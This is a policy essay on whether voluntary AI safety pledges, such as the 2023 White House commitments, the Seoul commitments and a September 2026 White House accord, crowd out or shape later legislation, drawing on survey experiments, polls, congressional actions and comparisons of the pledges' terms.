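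Kolcava's later experiment, on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019, tested what happens when someone disputes the companies' claims. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary efforts by supermarkets to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. The supermarket text named the chains Migros and Coop and described a promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. A third group read the same material as the second, followed by a mock magazine article that accused the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were.

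The accusation hurt the companies' reputation. On a seven-point scale, people who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective than the neutral group did. They were also more likely to think that environmental protection conflicted with the companies' interests. But their views on regulation hardly changed. Their support for mandatory reporting was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read the companies' claims without the accusation, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Support for a law to drastically reduce disposable products or gasoline and diesel cars did not differ significantly between these two groups.

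This counts against the defenders' version of the second premise, that people learn from a broken promise why promises are not enough. Swiss voters seem to have accepted that the companies were exaggerating without concluding that the government should step in. But the accusation came from a single article, and a long public scandal might have a larger effect.

The experiment also offers critics of pledges less evidence than they might expect, because reading about the companies' efforts did not significantly reduce average support for regulation in either industry. Kolcava suggests that people already had firm opinions, since about 44 percent of the sample named either plastic waste or car emissions as the most important environmental issue in Swiss politics. Participants may also have discounted the companies' claims, since the texts described what companies said they were doing, while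 the Stanford participants had to assume that companies did it.

The average also combines different reactions from the left and right. People on the left, and people who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading about the voluntary efforts. Those on the right became slightly more supportive, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the greenwashing accusation increased support further among some of them. This difference may explain part of the large drop among the activists in the Stanford study, who started out wanting strict rules and so had more room to lower their support. It also fits Dana and Nadler's finding that political orientation changes the effect.

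### From plastic packaging to frontier AI

No one seems to have run an experiment in which people were told about an AI pledge and then asked whether they wanted a law. In the closest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

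Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win, about four times the effect of giving authority to governments instead of companies. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale.

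If people care much more about safety than about who provides it, a pledge that convinced them AI was safe could remove much of their reason for wanting a law. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, while trust in technology firms has no significant association with support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. A pledge that makes a company look responsible without changing people's views of AI itself may therefore have little effect. These findings are correlations, though, and people who trust AI may differ from others in other ways.

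The Stanford results also depend on how many companies sign, and for AI it isn't obvious which companies to count. Participation in the September 2026 accord looks almost complete if legislators count only the leading American developers, but it falls well short if they include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. American legislators could reasonably leave out the Chinese developers, because a US law would have limited reach over models trained in China. With so few companies, a single refusal also makes a big difference. If one company out of seven refuses, participation is 86 percent. Based on the officials' answers in 2016, a pledge with that level of participation would correspond to a drop in support for regulation of perhaps 6 or 7 points, about half the effect of a unanimous pledge.

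Pledges are also much less visible in practice than in an experiment. The Stanford participants read about a pledge and gave their opinion of a law moments later. Most voters will never read an AI accord, and many will not hear that one exists. Suppose one adult in five hears about an accord, and support for regulation falls by 13 percentage points among them, in line with the experiments. National support would then fall by only 2.6 points.

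Legislators and their staff, by contrast, are very likely to know about a pledge that affects a bill they are working on. So if AI pledges do reduce demand for law, the effect probably works mainly through officials. In 2015, a deep pledge by a whole industry reduced officials' support for regulation only a little more than half as much as it reduced Audubon supporters', but a modest change matters more in someone who votes on the bill. Most of the officials were local, such as council members and mayors, and only 11 percent worked at the federal level, although the effects did not vary much between levels of government.

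Officials may also start from different views. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with everyone else. This elite group had a stronger preference for government authority over company authority, which might make a pledge less acceptable to them as a substitute for law. But they also put less weight on safety relative to innovation, so they might be content with fewer pledges and less law. The group is only a rough stand-in for legislators, who also have to consider party leaders and lobbyists.

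### What polls from the fall of 2026 can detect

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI around the time of the White House accord of September 29, 2026, but most of their polls are of little use for comparing opinion before and after it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC published the poll on October 8 but finished interviewing on September 28, the day before the accord. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. It came out on September 30, too soon to capture much reaction.

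Later polls also found large majorities for regulation. In a Harvard/Harris poll described on October 2 in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on October 7, most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the accord had reassured nearly everyone. But each pollster asked a different question, so the differences between their percentages don't show whether opinion changed.

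Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, up six points from December 2025. Americans had also become more likely to want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, although they still ranked it behind issues such as inflation. The New Delhi commitments, the August framework, and the accord all came between the two surveys, so these pledges did not stop support from growing. They may still have slowed it. If worrying news about AI would otherwise have raised support by nine points, for example, the six-point rise would be consistent with the pledges having lowered support by three points.

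The steady majority for slower development is even weaker evidence, because people's views on the pace of AI do not show whether they want a law. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still consider the companies' promises an adequate response. Others may think it is developing too fast because those promises drew their attention to the dangers. The majority could therefore have stayed steady whether pledges reduced demand for a law, increased it or had no effect.

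Even with the right question, a typical poll would probably miss an effect of the expected size. AP-NORC's poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Two polls of that size would have to differ by about 4 points before the difference clearly exceeded chance, and the effect in the illustration above was only 2.6 points. Two such polls could detect an effect only if nearly a third of adults heard about the accord and reacted as strongly as people did in the experiments.

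A survey experiment could do better by having half the participants read about the accord and half read about something unrelated. All would then say how much they wanted a law requiring the same audits and how much they wanted a stricter one. This would show whether the accord raises support for writing the audits into law, lowers support for stricter rules, or does both. Congressional staff would be the most informative participants, but they are hard to recruit in large numbers. Of the 608 officials who completed the 2016 Stanford survey, only about 36 worked for the federal government.

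## Washington's pledges and the laws Congress did not pass

Nobody has run that experiment on congressional staff, but Congress has left a record. The White House obtained safety promises from AI companies in July 2023 and again in August and September 2026. Over the same period, Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models. If the promises reduced the pressure to pass one, legislators' actions around those dates and the reasons they gave should reflect that.

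### The 2023 commitments and Biden's order

The eight commitments in the July 2023 pledge included having insiders and outsiders attack the companies' models to find dangerous flaws, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that commitments mentioning particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, which exempted GPT-4 and the other products then on sale. The announcement included no way to enforce the commitments, but the firm thought a company that broke them might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission.

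The Biden administration presented the pledge as a step toward law. The companies would keep to it until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House promised both an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation. But *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggested that the commitments might guide future rules "or perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would have less reason to hurry if companies behaved well on their own. The firm also described US legislators as still gathering information and not close to passing a national AI law, in which case the pledge had little legislation to displace.

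The executive order came 101 days later, on October 30, 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes it as directing the federal government to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Most of it instructed federal agencies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies. One required developers of very large models to give the government their safety test results, which made part of a voluntary pledge mandatory.

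The 2023 pledge led at first to federal rules, as its defenders had hoped. But Biden set those rules by executive order, which the next president could revoke alone, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The companies' pledge still applies by its own terms, because no federal regulation has replaced it.

The repeal of Biden's order also provides a test of whether his arrangements with the companies had reduced pressure on Congress to legislate. If they had, removing their binding part should have increased demand for a statute. Congress still did not pass a frontier safety law in the more than sixteen months between the repeal and Trump's own order on frontier models. The test is rough because the election that returned Trump to office also changed control of the Senate, and the 2023 pledge still existed on paper. Even so, it suggests that something else was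 the main obstacle to a law. If Congress did feel less pressure in 2024, Biden's order may have contributed more than the pledge, because the order was newer, broader and partly binding.

### A voluntary review of new models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began work on its own executive order. An early draft asked companies for access to advanced models 90 days before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports. Executives were due at the White House for a signing on May 21, but Trump canceled it because he disliked the text. He said he did not want "to do anything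 that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On June 2, he signed a version that shortened the window to 30 days, without holding a ceremony.

Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together so that defenders of critical infrastructure can prepare.

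Every step for developers is voluntary under the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This rules out mandatory licensing under the order, but Congress could still require licenses by statute. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order lets the White House postpone a decision while it considers new rules.

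The change from 90 days to 30 shows that industry won an easier request, not that it displaced a law, since the early draft already described a voluntary collaboration. The episode does illustrate how weak a negotiator is when it doesn't want to regulate. Companies had little reason to accept 90 days if the alternative was no order at all.

Congress still had mandatory options. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. The service cited a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that covers security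 testing of frontier models. It wrote that Congress could keep relying on voluntary cooperation or consider whether safety concerns called for federal requirements.

It is debatable how voluntary the review was. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited for administration approval before releasing the model broadly. The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps amount to a licensing system without a statute, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

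If that is right, companies were cooperating under a threat from the executive branch, not from Congress. A legislator who trusts the president may see less need for a statute if the administration can already stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress draws the opposite conclusion, and wants Congress to hold hearings and to guarantee disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. The White House had declined to publish the August framework that put the order into practice, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask about it. Here a voluntary scheme seems to have created some demand for law, partly to restrain the president.

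### September 29, 2026

By late September, pressure for a law was unusually strong, which is when forestalling theory predicts a pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a series of security incidents, some AI executives were calling for slower development, and the public was growing more skeptical. On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House.

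The companies that signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that day agreed to four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
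2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the process and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

In the 2026 text, the signers added that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they gave no date or condition for deciding. This is weaker than the language of 2023, when companies agreed to keep their promises until regulation arrived and the White House said it would pursue legislation.

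Trump signed, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch. Their absence may limit the accord's effect on legislators, since the officials in the Stanford experiments reacted most strongly when an entire industry took part. But a legislator worried mainly about the most advanced models might not notice that two companies are missing.

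No one announced a penalty for breaking the accord. In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) report that Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but they don't identify any. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI. As Duball points out, Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might have treated a broken promise as deception.

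Johnson's remarks outside the White House are the best evidence that the accord relieved pressure. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he pushed back on calls for regulation and said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", without committing to a bill. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not describe what he wanted in a law. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so his satisfaction with a pledge matters more than the opinions of many voters.

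Johnson also gave reasons unrelated to the accord. He told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force, which had already published principles and legislative proposals on AI. If the House couldn't agree on a bill before the accord, the accord didn't cause the disagreement. But it gave Johnson something to offer in place of a bill, which would be useful even to a Speaker who never intended to bring one to a vote.

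### The bill that Cruz blocked

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a frontier AI bill so new that it had no number yet. He sought unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Warner's bill addressed many of the same issues as the accord, so the accord could in principle have substituted for it. They differ mainly in who decides whether a company has done enough.

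| | Joint Commitment | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | Each company | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Outside check | An external auditor or evaluator that the company works with | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Problems and incidents | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's board | Developers report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security |
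| If a company falls short | No announced penalty | The board's standards are enforceable |

Cruz objected that the bill would make the safety board and the Commerce Department too powerful, and he wanted "independent judges" to have a role. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without both parties. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

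None of these reasons, as Roll Call reported them, was that the companies had promised to regulate themselves. This is weak evidence against displacement. If Cruz thought the accord was enough, that was an obvious argument to make, and he apparently didn't make it. He may have had no text to cite, because the White House published the accord later that day, though the meeting was no secret. Legislators also don't always give their real reasons. The stronger evidence is that several of Cruz's objections predated the accord. He had favored overriding state AI laws and had stressed competition with China for the past two years.

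Other senators took different views. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put safety above shareholder profit. He saw the prospect of self-regulation as a reason to legislate. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited the recent incidents and the steps some companies had taken in response, and still supported the bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an op-ed that day calling for mandatory national security testing before deployment. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described the process as convening the industry and working out which "self-imposed regs" companies could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification.

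Only Tillis comes close to suggesting that a pledge prepares the way for a law, and he was speaking loosely to reporters. No senator in Roll Call's account said the accord had changed their mind about legislation.

Warner's bill would almost certainly have failed that day even without the accord, because unanimous consent gave every senator a veto and Cruz had reasons to object. Senators often make such requests to put their opponents on record, and this one did that. To measure a loss of support, we would need to know how many votes the bill would have received in an ordinary vote, and the request doesn't show that.

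### A start or a finished job

The people who made the accord disagreed about its purpose. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei used the same phrase. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes this as treating the accord as mission accomplished. The AI law that Trump called on Congress to pass that day would replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

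Outside commentators divided over whether companies should define their own oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks they should not. In an article on Trump's national AI policy framework, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself." In a later article, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves developers free to decide its scope and scale. The text supports this objection, since a company that signed can decide what counts as a "robust" control and choose the auditor who checks it.

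Someone can accept this criticism and still want companies to help write the rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with companies through a common process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the resulting standards are enforceable. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the September accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

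The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more favorable assessment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He sees it as a move toward a standard for self-regulation, which Wheeler considers insufficient on its own.

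Neither assessment shows whether the accord displaced a law. Wheeler could be right that the accord is inadequate even if Congress would have done nothing without it, and a critic of regulation could welcome the accord because it did keep a law away. But Wheeler's criticism is relevant to how much harm displacement would do, because the more freedom companies have to define their own duties, the more the public loses if the accord takes the place of a law like Warner's.

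### Deadlines for the companies

The accord included no dates. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took up what should follow. The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control and accountability of models.

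On December 3, a little over two months after the accord, the White House announced deadlines that the task force and the six companies had agreed on. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

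These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta or xAI has hired an auditor. But the deadlines mostly require companies to set up a process. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The commitments the White House listed also don't include publishing the auditors' findings. In the forestalling models, the public benefits from a pledge only if it can see what the pledge delivers, and a company could meet all these deadlines without showing outsiders much.

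The deadlines would make sense whether the administration was preparing a law or trying to avoid one. If it was preparing a law, it would want to see the four steps working first. It would also want visible progress if it hoped to avoid a law, especially since Congress was back at work after the election and Schatz had urged it to take up AI that session.

### The proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

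Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator's power would come mainly from evaluating models and blocking those it finds dangerous. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, the kind of licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed.

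The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

All three proposals include a power to block a model, which the accord lacks. The SAFE AI Act would also send in government evaluators, whereas under the accord a company works with an auditor of its own. The drafters evidently did not treat the companies' four steps as the limit of what a law could require.

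The proposals don't prove that pressure for a law had grown, however. The Center for American Progress was already discussing the FRONTIER Act before the September accord, so the accord can't have inspired it. Any member can also draft a strict bill. Whether it passes in a Republican Congress depends on the views of members like Johnson, Thune and Cruz, and their colleagues had given these proposals little public support. If the accord did reduce demand for a law, it most likely did so among these cautious Republicans, while advocates of strict rules carried on as before.

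### Did the accord displace a law?

The accord may have displaced a law that would otherwise have passed (a substitute), filled an existing gap (a stopgap) or been a first step toward a law (a stepping stone).

If the accord displaced legislation, a bill should have lost support after September 29. Johnson's remarks are consistent with displacement, and so is the accord's timing, since the companies signed when alarm was at its height. But no frontier AI bill is known to have had the votes before the accord, and no legislator is on record as having dropped support because of it. Trump's opposition to federal legislation makes displacement even less likely, since Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

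The absence of a law is almost no evidence that the accord crowded out regulation. Suppose that, without the accord, Congress had a 10 percent chance of passing a frontier safety law by early December, which seems generous for nine weeks interrupted by an election. By the earlier calculation, seeing no law should raise an observer's confidence in crowding out from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

If the accord filled an existing gap, the obstacles to a law should be older than the accord and look much the same after it. That is largely what happened. Before the accord, Trump opposed legislation, the House lacked consensus, and Cruz wanted to override state laws. Congress had also failed to act in 2023, when Biden was asking for a law, and in 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order. A single obstacle that lasted through these changes would be a simpler explanation than a series of pledges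 that each happened to stop a law. But there may have been several obstacles, and the change of president surely mattered.

This reading is weakened by the possibility that a voluntary accord can prolong the gap in the law that it fills. The accord may have done little to stop a law in the fall of 2026 and still make one less likely in 2027, if Republicans who were becoming uneasy about AI decide to wait and see how the audits go. Cruz's own bill could show whether this is happening. He said on September 29 that he was working on it with Thune and Klobuchar, but it was not among the three major proposals that Transformer compared in December. The accord may have made the bill less urgent, or a bipartisan bill on a difficult subject may just take more than two months to write.

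If the accord were a first step toward law, officials and legislators should be building on it. There are hints of this in the sentence about codification, in Zuckerberg's and Amodei's remarks, and in the new deadlines. But the sentence commits nobody to anything, the deadlines apply to the companies' promises and not to a bill, and the three proposals before Congress rest mainly on government powers that the accord doesn't mention. The 2023 pledge moved further toward law in 101 days than the 2026 accord had after nine weeks, and the president in 2023 wanted to move in that direction.

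The gap reading therefore fits the federal record best so far. Displacement remains possible on a smaller scale, most plausibly through Johnson and other undecided Republicans, and there is little evidence yet of a path to law. The next few months should provide better evidence than the last few. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them just as the first deadlines under the accord come due. If Republicans who once worked on a bill then decline to back it and cite the new auditors as their reason, that would be the clearest sign of displacement in Washington so far. If they instead propose to make the audits mandatory, the accord will have started to lead to a law, though perhaps a weaker one than Warner's.

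## Whether a pledge fixes the lowest common standard

The third premise of the ossification argument is that a pledge could limit what a later law requires even if it stops no bill today. This premise combines two claims, that pledges set low standards at first and that those standards stay low. The wording of the main AI pledges somewhat supports the first claim. The second is harder to reconcile with how companies have rewritten their own promises since 2025.

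### Why consent lowers the terms

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the northeast Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal described his "law of the least ambitious programme". If a rule needs the consent of every important party, and they judge the rule purely on its own merits, they will agree only to what the least enthusiastic party accepts.

Suppose five AI developers are discussing how long outside testers should have with a new model before its release. One would accept at most 40 days, and the others at most 30, 20, 10 and 2.

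| Companies that sign | Days of testing per company | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

Leaving out the most reluctant company quadruples the total days of testing, and leaving out the next most reluctant raises the total by another 50%. After that, a stricter pledge no longer makes up for the testing lost when companies don't sign. Total days are a crude measure, though, because the company that would accept only two days may be the one whose models most need testing.

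Political scientists have suggested ways around this trade-off between breadth and depth. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group can cooperate more deeply if it starts with its keenest members and admits others later. Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off depends on holding every member to the same standard. If each developer in the example promised its own maximum instead, testers would get 102 days and no developer would have to stay out.

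The Seoul commitments of May 2024 work roughly as Gilligan described. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, which made it easier for developers as different as OpenAI and China's Zhipu to sign the same document. But a company can set its thresholds so high that its models are unlikely to reach them, and outsiders have trouble comparing one company's thresholds with another's.

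Underdal's law applies only when the parties judge a proposal on its own merits, and companies rarely do. As in the forestalling models, the threat of a law can lead even the least willing company to accept more than it otherwise would. That threat was weaker in September 2026 than in 2023 because the president opposed legislation. The least willing signer should therefore have had more influence over the 2026 accord.

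The best-documented case of terms being weakened to win companies' consent is the voluntary government review of new models, where the requested access fell from 90 days to 30 after industry objected. Checking whether the same happened with the companies' joint pledges would require the negotiating drafts, because the final texts show how demanding the pledges are but not who asked for what and who refused.

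### Four pledges compared

The Seoul commitments are the most specific of the four main texts. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
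|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Security testing before release, partly by independent experts | External testing as a best practice; companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work | Independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Danger thresholds | None | Each company sets its own and stops if it can't stay below them | None | None shared; signers will work on a common framework for managing risk |
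| Incident reporting | Companies share information on attempts to get around safeguards | General information sharing, with no duty to report incidents | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's board | Signers recognize the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents |
| Deadlines | None | Safety frameworks due by the February 2025 summit in France | None at first; dates for auditors and controls added in December | None |
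| Penalties | None | None | None announced | None |

Pledges now cover more stages of a model's development and use. The 2023 promise on testing applied before release, while the 2026 accord also covers training. In the Dutch government's published version of the Paris Call, developers promise to be able to shut down models even during training and internal use. This matters because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

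The 2026 accord changes what outsiders check more than how closely they check it. In 2023, the White House announced that independent experts would help test the models. Under the accord, as quoted by the Free Press Journal, an auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", so the auditor could truthfully report that a weak control meets that standard. The accord still goes further than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because an outsider will review the company's procedures as a whole and not only a finished model.

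The Paris Call says developers will support outside evaluation where appropriate and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changes nothing could reasonably claim to comply. All the signers also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. That promise is only as demanding as the national standards, so it adds almost nothing except in countries with firm rules.

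Incident reporting has become more specific. The 2023 companies agreed to share information about attempts to defeat their safeguards, while the Paris signers discuss serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI systems. But they only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Neither pledge sets a deadline for reporting.

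The later pledges are weaker on danger thresholds. The Paris Call refers approvingly to the Seoul commitments but contains no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The September accord doesn't require thresholds either. Its signers can still follow the ones they set after Seoul, but the accord doesn't oblige them to stop if a model crosses one.

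In 2023, companies promised to develop watermarks or similar tools for identifying AI-generated content, and to prioritize research on bias and privacy. The four steps of the 2026 accord include neither promise and concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on models that escape control. The narrower pledge may be just as demanding on the subjects it covers, but it does less for people worried mainly about fraud or discrimination.

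The accord gained deadlines in December, but the companies decide what each one requires. Stan lists a deadline for "minimum internal standards", which six companies could meet by each setting a different minimum.

None of the four pledges includes penalties. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the promises of frontier developers, and describes those promises as the weakest institutional design in the group. Under his test of accountability, an overseer must be able to observe what a company does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can do all three. The AI pledges have moved toward the first two, mostly by requiring reports to a company's own board, but have made no progress on the third.

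Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgment, and he warns that his sample can't show whether voluntary commitments are weak because highly capable models are inherently hard to oversee or because companies wrote themselves lenient rules. If the first explanation is right, a law might have some of the same problems.

### What the signers were already doing

At least some of the companies were already doing much of what they promised, including the testing in the 2023 pledge and some of the accord's steps. The same is true of the Seoul commitments, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the summit began, although Google DeepMind's was only a few days old.

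Other companies had to publish safety frameworks for the first time to meet the Seoul pledge. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in February, around the deadline, which suggests that the pledge caused them to publish when they did. Several other signers missed the deadline.

The practice that spread came from the three companies that had gone furthest, and the less willing companies moved toward it, which is the opposite of what Underdal's law would predict. The pledge's flexible design probably explains both the spread and its limits. Companies could agree to write a framework because they kept control of what went into it.

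The number of signers also doesn't predict how deep a pledge is. Seoul had the most companies and is the only one of the four to include thresholds, while the September accord had the fewest and includes none. This doesn't refute the trade-off, since there are only four cases and almost every one had a different government behind it, but it suggests that other things matter more.

A simple version of the trade-off does not easily explain the Paris Call, which stayed mild even without several reluctant parties. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The drafters may still have hoped to bring them in. According to the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, the declaration remains open to new endorsements. That version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities,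 while the French and Dutch versions add verification. If governments are still adjusting the text and seeking signatures, companies outside the agreement can influence its terms as much as those inside.

### How a low standard could harden

A weak pledge does lasting damage only if it makes a stricter rule harder to adopt. This can happen, for example, when companies have already spent money complying with the pledge.

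Suppose a strict rule is worth 100 to society and costs companies 80, for a net gain of 20. Now suppose companies have already spent 30 on a pledge worth 40, so moving to the strict rule would add a benefit of only 60. If everything they built for the pledge is still useful, the rule costs another 50 and brings a net gain of 10. If they have to start again, the rule costs the full 80 and brings a net loss of 20, even though it would have been worth adopting at the outset. In that case, the weaker standard can survive even if nobody is complacent or dishonest.

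Whether AI pledges become hard to change in this way therefore depends on how much of the work done for a pledge is also useful under a later law. A team that monitors models for one purpose can usually monitor them for another, and an auditor who knows a company's systems will be useful under almost any law. A power plant that has installed the wrong kind of filter can reuse less of its work. Past spending on compliance is probably a weaker obstacle to new rules in AI than in the industries for which economists developed the forestalling models.

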